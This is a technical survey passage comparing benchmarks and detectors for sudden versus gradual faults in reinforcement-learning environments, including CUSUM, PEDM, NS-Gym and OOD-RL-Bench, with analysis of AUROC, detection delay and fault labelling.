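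| Change in the score | Slack of 0 | Slack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Step of size 1 | 36 steps | 16 steps |
| Ramp of 0.01 per step | 85 steps | 90 steps |
| Step of size 0.4 | 91 steps | No alarm, except by chance |

A CUSUM with no slack is therefore slower on large sudden changes and works best on small ones that last. But its sum also tends to rise even when nothing has changed. In the example, it would raise a false alarm about every 1,400 steps without resets, or every 14 seconds for a robot running at 100 steps per second. The rule suits short episodes but would have to change for a machine that runs all day.

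A detector can also distinguish normal steps from changed ones well and still raise almost no alarms. With severely scaled actions in Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.95 but a detection time of 197 steps, so it missed the change in nearly every run, presumably because its threshold was too high. This fault was sudden and severe, the easiest kind to detect, so a high AUROC on a sudden change is weak evidence that a detector will raise an alarm, let alone in time for a slower fault.

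*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two, the mean of the last ten readings and a measure of how much the latest reading resembles the other nine. It reuses the scenarios from Haider and colleagues and from Nasvytis and colleagues, and every perturbation lasts from its onset to the end of the episode. DEEDEE beats DEXTER on 17 of the 24 tests with correlated noise and trains in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

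Aljaafari and colleagues describe the mean as highly responsive to slow drift, but none of their experiments include a ramp. The claim is plausible because the detector compares the mean with a fixed reference, the means of nominal runs, so the gap would keep growing on a ramp. The resemblance measure looks back at most nine steps, so a slow ramp barely affects it. In Pusher, DEEDEE has the same AUROC, 0.84, for the minor and the severe force, which again suggests that something other than the fault contributes to the score.

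### What a random onset achieves

Random onsets are useful mainly because they prevent a detector from learning when to raise the alarm. If every fault began at step 166, a timer set to that step would detect every fault without delay and without using any data. With random onsets, the timer would usually fire too early or too late.

Random onsets also give a fairer measure of the average detection delay, because the changes begin at many states of the CUSUM and many phases of the agent's movement, such as when a robot's foot is on the ground or in the air.

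Scores that merely rise with time still do well, however. A useless detector whose score is the number of the current step gets a perfect AUROC of 1 if the tester calculates the AUROC for each run and then averages, as Danesh and Fern do. If the tester pools the steps of all runs and the onset is equally likely at any step, the detector still gets 0.83. With the same pooling, a score that steadily falls during a run gets 0.17, which the reporting rule of Nasvytis and colleagues would also turn into 0.83.

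When Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors on clean runs, where nothing had changed, eight still appeared to detect something. In their preliminary tests on a single agent, adding the agent's actions to the states a detector received appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With ten agents and a matched-time comparison, the gain fell to 0.01. Matched-time comparisons work with random onsets as well as fixed ones.

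The other advantage of these tests is that sudden changes make the labels easy to justify, because the perturbation is at full size at every time step after the onset. If the change is gradual, the tester has to decide how to label the first time steps, when the perturbation is still small.

Random onsets are harder to combine with gradual changes, because the episode can end before a change reaches full size, and the size it reaches depends on when it started. If a fault takes 400 steps to reach full size in a 500-step episode, it gets to full size with an onset at step 50 but only to an eighth of it with an onset at step 450. Missed late onsets then look like failures of the detector. Testers can avoid this by making episodes much longer than the change takes, or by drawing onsets only from the early part of the episode.

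None of these benchmarks varies how fast a given fault develops. Danesh and Fern include one growing fault, but it also differs from their other seven in what it does to the sensors and possibly in its final size. The other benchmarks compare faults of different kinds and sizes that all arrive in a single step. So none of the benchmarks can show how much later a detector would raise the alarm if the same fault took 10, 100 or 1,000 steps to develop.

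## Simulators that control the speed of change, 2020 to 2026

While the early detection benchmarks relied on sudden changes, other researchers were building simulators in which conditions could also change slowly. They wanted to know whether an agent still earns reward, or can relearn its task, as its world changes. An agent has more time to adjust to a slow change, so their simulators let the experimenter choose the schedule of changes.

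### Wear and repair between episodes

With their 2020 paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the Real-World RL suite. Its four simulated tasks are swinging up a pole on a cart and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. The experimenter picks a physical parameter, such as the length of the pole or the friction under the feet, sets its lower and upper limits, and chooses one of eight schedules. The parameter can stay constant, take a new random value at each update, or follow a random walk. Two drift schedules move it either up or down until it reaches a limit, where it stays. Two cyclic schedules also move it in one direction, but return it to the opposite limit each time, and a saw wave reverses direction at each limit. The simulator updates the parameter after a set number of episodes, so the parameter never changes within an episode.

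The upward cyclic schedule represents wear and repair, and the growth at each update comes from a normal distribution. In the mildest of four versions of the pole task, the pole's length varies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the distribution has a standard deviation of 0.02. In the harshest, the length varies between 0.3 and 3.0, and the standard deviation is 0.2. If the growth is the absolute value of the draw, it averages 0.8 standard deviations, so the pole goes from its shortest to its longest in about 13 updates in the mildest version and 17 in the harshest. With one update per episode, an agent that trains for 30,000 episodes goes through roughly 2,000 cycles.

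Wear is then part of the agent's nominal conditions, and a detector fitted on its later training runs should not raise an alarm when the pole grows. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also tested agents trained without perturbation by setting a parameter to a different constant value, and in many cases the agent failed completely. They did not run these agents through a cycle of wear, which would have been the closest match to a machine that leaves the factory in good condition.

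The suite's sensor faults happen within an episode. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied the chance that a sensor sticks at each step, up to 70 per cent, and separately the number of steps it stays stuck, up to 50. A sensor is stuck about a tenth of the time whether it has a 10 per cent chance of sticking for one step or a 1 per cent chance of sticking for ten. The second setting produces longer bursts, which a CUSUM catches more easily, so an experimenter could vary the length of the bursts while keeping the share of faulty steps nearly the same.

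### Changes within an episode, with or without a warning

NS-Gym, the toolkit by Keplinger and colleagues, also lets physical parameters change during an episode. In one example from their paper, a cart balances a pole whose mass grows by 0.1 at every step, while gravity follows a random walk that updates every three steps. *AbideGym* (2025) also changes the environment during an episode, with perturbations triggered by a timeout and a world that changes size.

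Unlike the other simulators, NS-Gym lets the experimenter decide how much the agent is told about a change. The agent may receive nothing, a flag for each parameter that has changed, or the flag together with the size of the change. Agents that plan ahead can also get a model of the world as it currently is, but not of how it will change later. Keplinger and colleagues assume that a separate monitor, such as an anomaly detector, produces the flag, but they do not build one. The simulator sets the flag itself, so the flag is never late or wrong.

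NS-Gym can therefore measure how much a perfect alarm would help an agent. In the pole-balancing task, the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up. Keplinger and colleagues tested Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that simulates many possible futures before each action. When the pole's mass grew at every step, the planner averaged 703 points with notification and 149 without. When the mass jumped once from 0.1 to 1.0, it averaged 634 with notification and 601 without, a difference well within the noise. This suggests that notification can help much more with a growing change than with a single jump, but other planners gave different results. AlphaZero, which guides its search with a trained network, did slightly worse with notification when the mass kept growing, scoring 204 points against 251 without.

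Most of the sudden and gradual tests in NS-Gym also differ in how large the change becomes. The sudden tests raise the pole's mass to 1.0 or 1.5 and leave it there, while the gradual test keeps increasing it without limit. An agent trained beforehand with double deep Q-learning, a standard method, kept the pole up for 139 steps after the jump to 1.5 and for 96 steps when the mass kept growing. By step 96 the growing mass had reached about 9.7, more than six times the mass after the jump, so the lower score is not evidence that gradual changes are harder to cope with.

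### Counting jumps or adding up change

Theorists describe a changing environment in two ways. A piecewise-stationary environment stays the same between jumps to new conditions, which happen at unknown steps. In *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2024), Liu, Lu and colleagues model this as a sequence of K environments separated by K − 1 unknown switch points, and assume nothing about the time between them. The difficulty depends on the number of jumps, N.

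The other description allows change at every step but limits the total. For a single parameter θ, the total variation over T steps is

B = |θ(2) − θ(1)| + |θ(3) − θ(2)| + … + |θ(T) − θ(T − 1)|,

and the limit on B is the variation budget. For a whole environment, each term is the largest change in any expected reward or in the probabilities of what happens next. Keplinger and colleagues trace the piecewise-stationary model to Garivier and Moulines (2011) and the budget to Besbes and colleagues (2014). Both wrote about bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown pay-offs.

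For the robot joint, the same budget can allow very different changes. Friction is measured in multiples of its nominal value, so doubling it uses a budget of 1.

| What the friction does | Number of changes, N | Total variation, B | Largest departure from nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles in one step | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Doubles over 1,000 steps, by 0.001 each | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Doubles during ten lifts and returns to normal after each | 20 | 20 | 100% |
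| Rises by 0.001 and falls back, 500 times | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

The jump, the ramp and the tiny flutter in the last row all have the same budget, though no operator would care about the flutter. The budget therefore doesn't determine how severe a fault is or how soon a detector could notice it. The simple detector from the earlier example takes much longer to notice the ramp than the jump.

For a learner that has to adapt, counting jumps gives a better guarantee when changes are sudden, while a budget for the total amount of change gives a better one when they are gradual. In bandit problems, standard methods lose about √(NT) in reward over T choices when the number of jumps is limited to N, and about B^(1/3) · T^(2/3) when the budget is limited to B, leaving out constants and logarithms. If T is a million and B is 1, the first formula gives a loss of 1,000 for a single jump and the second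 gives 10,000. For a ramp of 1,000 small moves with the same budget, the first gives about 32,000 and the second still gives 10,000.

Many of these methods adapt by learning only from a window of recent data. They work without raising an alarm, which suits a system that only has to keep earning reward but doesn't help an operator decide when to repair a machine. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri object in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that such methods assume either a fixed number of changes or a known limit on the total variation, and in practice an engineer rarely knows either.

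### Tests that spend a budget at different speeds

NS-Gym includes a pair of tests that make the same total change at different speeds. Both use CliffWalking, in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. At first, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. In the sudden version, the probability of doing so falls from 1 to 0.8 after the first step. In the gradual version, it falls by 0.02 at each of the first ten steps until it reaches 0.8.

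The gradual version is never more slippery than the sudden one, so agents should do at least as well in it. AlphaZero did when it wasn't notified of the change, scoring 76 in the gradual version and 64 in the sudden one. But two planners did much worse in the gradual version. RATS, which is designed for worlds in which each change is small, scored −708 there and −232 in the sudden version, and ADA-MCTS scored −1,145 and −524. The gradual version's ten slightly safer steps can't plausibly explain why these scores were so much lower, so the two sets of runs probably also differed in some other way.

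Later simulators make the budget easier to control. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates a random environment and a random target, and uses a budget set by the experimenter to move from one to the other. When it reaches the target, it draws a new one. It also includes a task designed to make exploration hard, with abrupt and gradual versions.

*Tracking Drift* compares abrupt, linear and periodic changes during training, and keeps all three within the same limits. In its simplest tasks, which involve reaching a goal, the goal either jumps a distance of 0.5 or slides the same distance gradually. In its simulated robot tasks, the abrupt version multiplies the body's mass by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 at each change point, while the linear version moves the factor from one limit to the other. If each factor applies to the original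 mass, the factor changes by 0.2 on average in a jump, compared with 0.6 in the linear version. The two versions then differ in the size of the change as well as its speed, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

### Novelty that arrives between games and stays

The American defence research agency DARPA tested detection directly in its SAIL-ON programme, though not in the same kind of simulator. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), one group of teams built novelties and evaluations, and another built agents that had to detect, characterise and cope with the novelties. These ranged from new objects and actions to new rules and goals.

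A trial consists of many games or tasks in a row. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes Monopoly trials in which the agent plays 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluators introduce a novelty in one game and keep it for the rest of the trial.

*NovPhy* (2023) defines the programme's main detection measure, for a set of physical-reasoning tasks, as the percentage of correctly detected trials. A trial counts only if the agent reports novelty after the novel tasks have begun and raises no false alarm during the normal tasks before them. The score therefore depends on when the novelty arrives. An agent that raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal games has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30 of them without one, but only a 49 per cent chance of getting through 70.

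The second measure is the detection delay, which counts novel tasks up to and including the one in which the agent reports the change. An agent that notices a new Monopoly rule on its first move has the same delay as one that notices it on the last move of the same game. This measure is too coarse for a robot that could break something within an episode. But because each game starts afresh, a score that rises during a game is not mistaken for a novelty.

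The Monopoly results also show that coping with a change is different from detecting it. In one group of novelties, the agent's detection accuracy was 40 per cent in the easy version and 48 per cent in the hard one, but its win rate fell from 71 to 29 per cent. In another group, the agent won 82 per cent of its games in the hard version, compared with 76 per cent without any novelty, although its detection accuracy was 32 per cent. The labels "easy" and "hard" refer to coping, so they don't predict how hard a novelty is to detect.

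*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) scores an agent 1 if it detects and characterises the novelty and completes its mission, and 0.5 if it detects the novelty accurately but understands it only well enough to abort. A simulator that reports only the task reward cannot give this partial credit for detecting novelty without adapting to it.

In this design, every novelty arrives at full size, so the trials cannot measure how detection depends on the speed of change. Evaluators could introduce some novelties gradually, for example by raising the rents in Monopoly by 1 per cent per game. An all-or-nothing rule has no intermediate size, but evaluators could apply it in a growing share of games, as in the blends that data-stream researchers use.

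### What is missing for a test of detectors

| Simulator or trial | Schedules | When conditions change | What the agent learns about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite, physical parameters | Constant, new random values, random walk, drift up or down, cycle up or down, saw wave | Between episodes | Nothing |
| Real-World RL suite, sensor and motor faults | Signals that stick or drop out for a set number of steps | Within episodes | Nothing |
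| SAIL-ON trials | One sudden, lasting novelty | In one game, then in all later games | Nothing; the agent has to report it |
| NS-Gym | Updates at every step, at intervals, at random or stepwise, by fixed increments, random walks or the user's own rule | Within or between episodes | Nothing, a flag, the size of the change, or an up-to-date model |

The Real-World RL suite and NS-Gym offer the schedules of change that the detection benchmarks lacked, but Dulac-Arnold et al. and Keplinger et al. evaluated agents only on task performance. A test of a detector also needs a record of when the change began, a run without the change for comparison, and a count of false alarms.

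The onset would be the easiest to add. NS-Gym's flags already mark the steps at which a parameter changes, so an experimenter could hide them from the detector and use them as labels. Adding up the reported changes would show how far a ramp has progressed at each step. *Space-sampled Value Decay*, which uses NS-Gym, comes close to this. In a lunar-lander task with several landing pads, its random schedule produces an average of eight flips in a million steps, and the published result files record the step of each flip.

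A matched-time comparison would need little more than a second run with a constant schedule. False alarms are harder to study because NS-Gym currently raises its flag only when something has changed, so an agent is never penalized for trusting it completely. Experimenters could delay the flag by 100 steps in some runs, raise it at random in others, and measure how much each kind of error reduces reward.

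Researchers have tested learning agents with built-in detectors in other environments. *DARLING* (2026) uses both abrupt and gradual changes in the same navigation tasks. In the abrupt version, the best and second-best destinations swap rewards at random times. In the gradual version, their rewards cross over linearly during the run. A run with five swaps changes the rewards about five times as much as one slow crossing, so the two versions differ in the total amount of change as well as in speed.

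Liu and colleagues tested their detector in the first-person shooting game ViZDoom. The detector summarises the agent's behaviour in each round of training and measures the distance between the summaries of successive rounds. It then shuffles the data from both rounds many times and reports a change if the real distance is larger than nearly all the distances from the shuffled data. This sets the threshold automatically, but comparing each round only with the one before tends to hide slow changes. Liu and colleagues say they address only sudden changes.

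Canonaco and colleagues' method can compare rounds that are further apart. Because the agent's policy changes as it learns, they reweight the rewards from both rounds to estimate what one common policy would have earned in each. They then test whether the two estimates differ significantly and add up the results over time with a CUSUM. Using an older round as the reference should help detect slow changes, but the reweighting works only if the two policies are similar enough. In a simple test task where the world did not change, the false-alarm rate was close to 5 per cent for similar policies, but fell to 0.9 per cent and then to zero as the policies moved apart. A test that never raises a false alarm at such distances would probably miss real changes too. As an agent keeps learning, its old data therefore becomes less useful as a reference for detecting slow changes.

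This difficulty disappears if the agent stops learning before the test. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt by using their recent history as input while their networks stay fixed, includes a plan for such a test in NS-Gym. The experimenter freezes the agent after training and doesn't notify it of the change, so it can detect the change only from its own history. The plan compares agents that keep their whole history, agents that keep only the recent part, and agents that know exactly when the change happened. Running it with a jump and a ramp of the same final size would show how much performance an agent loses at each speed by having to discover the change. Measuring detection delay would still require the agent to report when it noticed.

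## One fault, sudden and gradual: the paired tests of 2026

In July 2026 Mittag and colleagues published a test that scores detectors on both a sudden fault and the same fault introduced gradually. Their benchmark, OOD-RL-Bench, injects the fault into a simulated spacecraft. In another version, the fault acts only while the agent fires one particular engine.

### At once, on a ramp, or with one engine

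The spacecraft is the lunar lander from Gymnasium, a standard collection of test tasks. At each step the agent receives eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground) and fires the left, right or main engine, or does nothing. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy for 210,000 steps, until it landed reliably, and then froze it. They fitted eight detectors on 30 clean runs and recorded 20 runs for each fault. A run lasts at most 500 steps, and every fault begins at step 166.

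The fault exaggerates the lander's motion. At each step, the simulator multiplies the change in state by a factor and writes the result back before the agent acts again. In the sudden version, the factor jumps from 1 to 1 + 1.5σ, where σ is the severity. At σ = 0.8 the factor is 2.2, so a lander that would have dropped 10 centimetres in one step drops 22. In the gradual version, which Mittag and colleagues liken to lubricant running out or a joint stiffening, the factor rises linearly over 200 steps and stays at its full value for the remaining 134. In the last version, the simulator applies the full factor only on steps when the agent commands the main engine.

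PEDM, which scores prediction errors, and a detector based on time-series features had the highest average AUROCs across the benchmark's nine faults. The time-series detector summarises the most recent states with statistics such as means and slopes, then scores how unusual those statistics are.

| Version of the fault | PEDM, AUROC | PEDM, false positives at 95% detection | PEDM, delay in steps | Time-series features, AUROC | Time-series features, delay in steps |
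|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.927 | 17% | 297 | 0.899 | 27 |
| Ramp over 200 steps | 0.869 | 49% | 326 | 0.799 | 81 |
| Main engine only | 0.636 | 88% | 334 | 0.489 | At least 146 |

Mittag and colleagues calculated the false-positive figures by lowering the threshold until the detector flagged 95 per cent of the perturbed steps, then measuring the share of clean steps it also flagged. A detector that only guessed would flag 95 per cent of the clean steps.

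Both detectors did worse on the ramp than on the sudden fault, but PEDM's delays are weak evidence for this because it almost never raised an alarm on either. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at its highest score on any clean step held out from training, and most perturbed steps score below that. Over the 20 ramp runs, PEDM's delays add up to only 158 steps less than if every run had the maximum delay of 334. A single alarm 176 steps after the onset would account for the difference. In their later paper on transition irreversibility, they set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores instead, and its average delay on four other faults was 12.5 steps.

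The time-series detector does raise alarms, but its delay tripled from 27 steps to 81. By step 81 the ramp has covered two fifths of its range, so if the ramp ends at σ = 0.8, the lander's motion is about 1.5 times its normal size. The alarms are probably not just chance, because the detector took at least 146 steps to raise one on the main-engine fault, which it could not tell from clean flight.

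### How much of the gap is size

The ramp is a weaker fault than the step for most of the time that the benchmark scores it. Over the 334 steps after the onset, its average size is

(200 × 0.5 + 134 × 1) / 334 ≈ 0.70

of the full size. Mittag and colleagues also ran PEDM on the sudden fault at five severities, which makes it possible to estimate how it would score on a sudden fault 70 per cent as large. The estimate below is not theirs, and it is rough.

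| Severity of the sudden fault | PEDM, AUROC | PEDM, false positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.927 | 17% |

The sudden fault in the main results must have had severity 0.8, because its scores match the last row exactly. The estimate uses an assumed severity of 0.8 for the ramp too, because Mittag and colleagues list the ramp's severity only in the benchmark's configuration file. Seventy per cent of 0.8 is 0.56, and a straight line between the rows for 0.4 and 0.6 gives an AUROC of 0.871 there. PEDM's actual AUROC on the ramp was 0.869.

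The agreement is partly luck, because PEDM's AUROC rises steeply at small fault sizes and flattens at large ones. A better estimate is the average, over all 334 steps, of the AUROC for the size the ramp has reached at each step, starting from 0.5 at size zero. This gives 0.84, so PEDM did slightly better on the ramp than the fault's size alone would predict. One possible reason is that the lander has already left its normal path by the later steps, which makes them easier to detect.

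The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed severity. If the ramp had ended at 0.6, the same calculation would give a prediction of 0.80, which PEDM would have beaten by more. If it had ended at the maximum of 1, the prediction would be about 0.87, assuming an AUROC of 0.95 for a sudden fault of that size.

PEDM's lower AUROC on the ramp is probably due to the smaller average fault rather than a particular weakness on gradual change. Its design would suggest the same, because PEDM has no memory. This explanation does not apply to a drifting sensor, which also corrupts PEDM's input, or to a detector with a moving reference.

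The ramp's average size does not explain its false positives, because the measure depends on the weakest perturbed steps. At the ramp's average severity of 0.56, the table implies a rate of 31 per cent, but PEDM's rate on the ramp was 49 per cent, the same as for a sudden fault of severity 0.3. A detector that has to flag 95 per cent of the 334 perturbed steps may miss only about 17. The first 50 steps of the ramp are at or below a quarter of full size, so the detector has to flag at least 33 of them even if it flags every later step. This requires a threshold so low that many clean steps exceed it. An operator who insists on catching nearly every step of a slow fault would therefore get many false alarms, though one alarm early in the ramp is usually enough.

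### A fault that acts with one engine

The version limited to the main engine was the hardest of the three to detect. PEDM had the best AUROC, 0.636, but raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs. CUSUM raised its alarms soonest, after 146 steps on average, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so those alarms were probably false.

As with the ramp, much of the low score comes from the label, which also covers the steps when the main engine is off. If PEDM separated the main-engine steps as well as it separated the sudden fault, and guessed on the rest, an AUROC of 0.636 would mean that the engine fired on about a third of the steps. Even a detector that was perfect on that third and guessed on the rest would reach only 0.66. Mittag and colleagues do not report how often the engine fired, so this is only a consistency check. An AUROC over all steps is a poor measure for a fault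 that acts only when the engine fires. The AUROC over main-engine steps alone would show whether a detector recognises the fault when it acts, and the detection delay would show how many firings it needs to do so.

### Why CUSUM did not lead on the ramp

Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to do well on the ramp, but its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.495, the lowest of the eight detectors. PEDM did best on the ramp.

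The likely reason is what the CUSUM adds up. For OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues list several signals it could use, including state residuals and a dynamics model's prediction error, but do not specify which one they chose. In their later paper, the CUSUM takes the raw state. It standardises each component, such as the lander's height or speed, by its clean mean and spread, adds up deviations in both directions, and uses the largest sum as the score. The sums decay, so old deviations gradually drop out.

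A lander's height is supposed to change during a run. Suppose it starts two standard deviations above its average over all clean steps. With a slack of 0.5, the CUSUM gains 1.5 at every step the lander stays there, so after 20 steps it reaches 30, six times the threshold of 5 in the earlier examples, before any fault has occurred. Clean and faulty runs both produce large sums that differ by comparatively little. This CUSUM measures the lander's height, but the fault changes how one state leads to the next.

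The later results support this explanation, because the CUSUM did about equally badly on both schedules. Its AUROC was 0.490 for the sudden fault and 0.501 for the ramp on the lander, and 0.414 and 0.428 on Acrobot, the two-link arm. If the slack had been too large for slow changes, the CUSUM would have done well on the sudden fault and badly on the ramp.

A CUSUM of PEDM's scores would be a fairer test of accumulation, but neither paper includes one. The closest is DEXTER+C, which adds a CUSUM to DEXTER. DEXTER+C had a lower AUROC than plain DEXTER on the sudden fault and on the ramp in all three environments where Mittag and colleagues could test both. On the lander's ramp, for example, DEXTER+C scored 0.657 and DEXTER scored 0.679. AUROC may not suit an accumulating score, because the sum is still small in the first steps after onset, however clear the fault. The delay to the first alarm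 would be a better measure, but the later paper gives no delays for these faults.

### When a clean run looks faulty

Every fault starts at step 166, so every perturbed step comes late in the run. Mittag and colleagues note that prediction errors tend to grow towards the end of an episode, especially near ground contact. A detector can therefore give higher scores after step 166 because the lander is about to touch down.

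When Mittag and colleagues scored clean runs as if a fault had begun, Lyapunov divergence reached an AUROC of 0.81, and five other detectors, including PEDM, CUSUM and the time-series detector, had between 0.64 and 0.68. The bias can also lower the AUROC. A kernel density estimate, which gives a high score to rarely visited states, had an AUROC of 0.376, presumably because the lander's early states vary more than its later ones. A real fault would have to cancel that trend before the detector appeared to detect anything.

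The simplest correction is to subtract the amount by which a detector's AUROC on clean runs exceeds 0.5. If a detector reaches 0.81 on clean runs, its score on faulty runs drops by 0.31. Mittag and colleagues report this adjusted value as a diagnostic, but it underrates good detectors because AUROC cannot exceed 1. A detector that separated the perturbed steps perfectly but scored 0.68 on clean runs would drop from 1 to 0.82.

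The paired tests therefore rely on the matched-time comparison, in which a trend shared by the faulty run and its clean twin can't help a detector tell them apart. Without this correction, the Lyapunov detector looked nearly as good as PEDM, with an average AUROC over the nine faults of 0.901 against 0.935. With it, the averages fell to 0.539 for the Lyapunov detector and 0.874 for PEDM.

Because the comparison pools all the steps after the onset, a strong trend in a detector's score can still hide a real response, although it no longer inflates the AUROC. For example, a detector's score might normally be the number of the current step, and a fault might add 10 to it. The faulty run then scores 10 higher than its clean twin at every step, so anyone who knew the normal score for each step could detect the fault at once. But the pooled comparison also compares step 200 of the faulty run with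 step 400 of the clean one, and the AUROC is only 0.53.

A detector can remove the trend itself by learning the normal score for each step of an episode from clean runs. In the later paper, Mittag and colleagues compared this method with a single calibration for all steps. Calibrating each step separately raised the AUROC by 0.009 and shortened the average delay by 16 steps. The method works because each episode starts from a similar position and follows a similar course. A robot that runs all day has no episode steps to calibrate against, though a machine with a repeated work cycle could use its position in the cycle instead.

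Matched-time scores also reflect a fault's later effects. If a fault delays the landing by 50 steps, the faulty lander is still in the air when its twin is on the ground, so a detector that responds only to height will score well. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include these effects. They found, for example, that the density estimate was best at detecting a stuck engine, and they attribute this to the lander's changed path, since that detector does not use the commands. On a ramp, this indirect evidence comes late because the faulty run and its twin stay close together until the fault has grown.

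### Where a ramp begins

Mittag and colleagues label every step from the onset on as perturbed, for both the ramp and the sudden fault. On the first of these steps, the ramp's factor is still exactly 1, so the faulty run is identical to its twin and no detector could tell them apart.

The score depends heavily on where the label starts. The step-by-step estimate above gives PEDM an AUROC of 0.84 when the label starts at the onset and 0.91 when it starts 100 steps later, with the ramp half complete. If the label starts when the ramp reaches full size, the estimate is 0.927, exactly as for the sudden fault. With the same detector and data, moving the label from the onset to the halfway point therefore raises the score by more than the measured gap of 0.058 between the sudden fault and the ramp.

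Delay is better measured from the onset of the fault. On average, the time-series detector raised its alarm 81 steps into the ramp. If the label started at the halfway point, a typical alarm would count as false, even though operators want early alarms from a detector of wear. A tester can also report the size of the fault at the alarm, which distinguishes a detector that responds to small faults from one that only waits longer.

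Separate AUROCs for parts of the ramp, such as the first quarter, the rest of the climb and the period at full size, would be more informative. The first would show how well a detector picks up an early fault, and the last would be comparable with the AUROC for a sudden fault. This is easy with matched-time comparison, since the nominal steps come from the clean twin. If a tester instead compares steps within one run, starting the fault label late would count the early, slightly faulty steps as nominal.

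A label could also depend on the fault's effect. When choosing severities for the later paper, Mittag and colleagues measured how far each faulty run departed from its clean twin, without using any detector. A tester could start the label once that distance passes a set threshold. But if a policy compensates well, the runs stay close and the label starts late, or never, even as the joint wears out. The label would then miss the steps that matter most for a maintenance alarm.

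### Six environments, and no ramp in the headline score

OOD-RL-Bench's published results come from one task and one policy, so the difference between the sudden fault and the ramp could be specific to that policy. The later paper uses ten independently trained policies in each of six environments: the lander, Acrobot, the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. It compares fifteen detectors, including a new one called ACTI. ACTI uses one network to predict the next state and another to infer the previous state from the next one. It scores how far the difference between their fits is from its normal value at that time step, and averages this over the latest 20 steps.

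ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Neither average includes any ramps, because of how Mittag and colleagues selected the faults.

To choose severities without looking at how any detector performed, the researchers first ran each fault with a pilot policy on 20 random seeds and measured its effect on the data. They then picked five levels, at roughly 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the largest effect the fault could produce in that environment. They dropped a fault from an environment if a higher severity produced a smaller effect, if they could not find five distinct levels, or if the simulation became numerically unstable. Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed. The headline score uses only the four faults that passed in all six environments: sensor noise, sensor dropout, a shift in all the readings and a stuck actuator. All four start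 abruptly. The simulator applies only the stuck actuator live, and the other three are edits to recordings.

The ramp failed in HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid because the simulation became unstable at high severities. The sudden version of the same fault failed in all three for the same reason, so the instability comes from exaggerating the motion and has little to do with the schedule. Multiplying a walking robot's movements probably pushes its feet into the floor, which makes the simulator produce enormous forces. Changing a physical parameter such as joint friction instead might avoid this. The paper has no ramp results for the simulated robots, where gradual wear would be most realistic.

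The ramp did pass on the lander, Acrobot and Breakout. It takes 200 steps to reach full size on the first two and 400 on Breakout, where episodes are twice as long, so it averages about 70 per cent of full size after the onset on all three. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five severity levels. The last column shows how much of each detector's lead over guessing (its AUROC minus 0.5) remains on the ramp. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 on the sudden fault and 0.7 on the ramp would keep 0.2/0.3, or 67 per cent.

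| Environment | Detector | Sudden fault | Ramp | Lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | PEDM | 0.790 | 0.729 | 79% |
| Lander | Time-series features | 0.723 | 0.657 | 70% |
| Lander | DEXTER | 0.737 | 0.679 | 76% |
| Acrobot | PEDM | 0.948 | 0.894 | 88% |
| Acrobot | Time-series features | 0.621 | 0.584 | 69% |
| Acrobot | DEXTER | 0.766 | 0.707 | 78% |
| Breakout | PEDM | 0.727 | 0.667 | 74% |
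| Breakout | Time-series features | 0.917 | 0.847 | 83% |
| Breakout | DEXTER | 0.874 | 0.801 | 80% |

These numbers fit the explanation based on average size. If a detector's lead over guessing grew in proportion to the fault, the detector would keep 70 per cent of that lead on a ramp averaging 70 per cent of the full fault. It would keep more if its lead levelled off for larger faults, as PEDM's does on the lander, and less if it barely responded to small faults. The density estimate and the autoencoder (a network that scores how badly it reconstructs a state) kept only 55 and 58 per cent on the lander, but their AUROCs were so close to 0.5 that these percentages are rough.

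Mittag and colleagues set the levels for the sudden fault and the ramp separately, as shares of the largest effect of each, so the levels may not correspond exactly. For example, the ramp's middle level may end at a different factor from the sudden fault's.

Using ten policies makes the gap more convincing. For PEDM on the lander, the 95 per cent intervals for the sudden fault (0.764 to 0.821) and the ramp (0.704 to 0.759) don't overlap. Both AUROCs are lower than in the first paper, mainly because they include mild severities. PEDM's scores at the five severities in the first paper also average 0.79.

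The ranking of the detectors hardly depended on whether the fault was sudden or gradual. On the lander, ACTI led PEDM on the sudden fault, 0.805 to 0.790, and PEDM led ACTI on the ramp, 0.729 to 0.724. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The rest of the order was almost the same. On Breakout, the time-series detector was best on both. A detector chosen for its AUROC on a sudden fault would therefore probably also do well on a ramp of the same fault, at least among detectors like these, which have a fixed reference.

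The type of fault matters more than whether it starts suddenly or gradually. On the lander, ACTI averaged 0.934 for the four common faults, but 0.805 for the sudden exaggeration of motion and 0.724 for the ramp. Including the ramp as a fifth fault would have lowered its average to 0.892. ACTI's largest advantage over PEDM was on the mildest level of the common faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. Its results on the lander don't show that it also does well on the early part of a ramp, when the fault is still mild.

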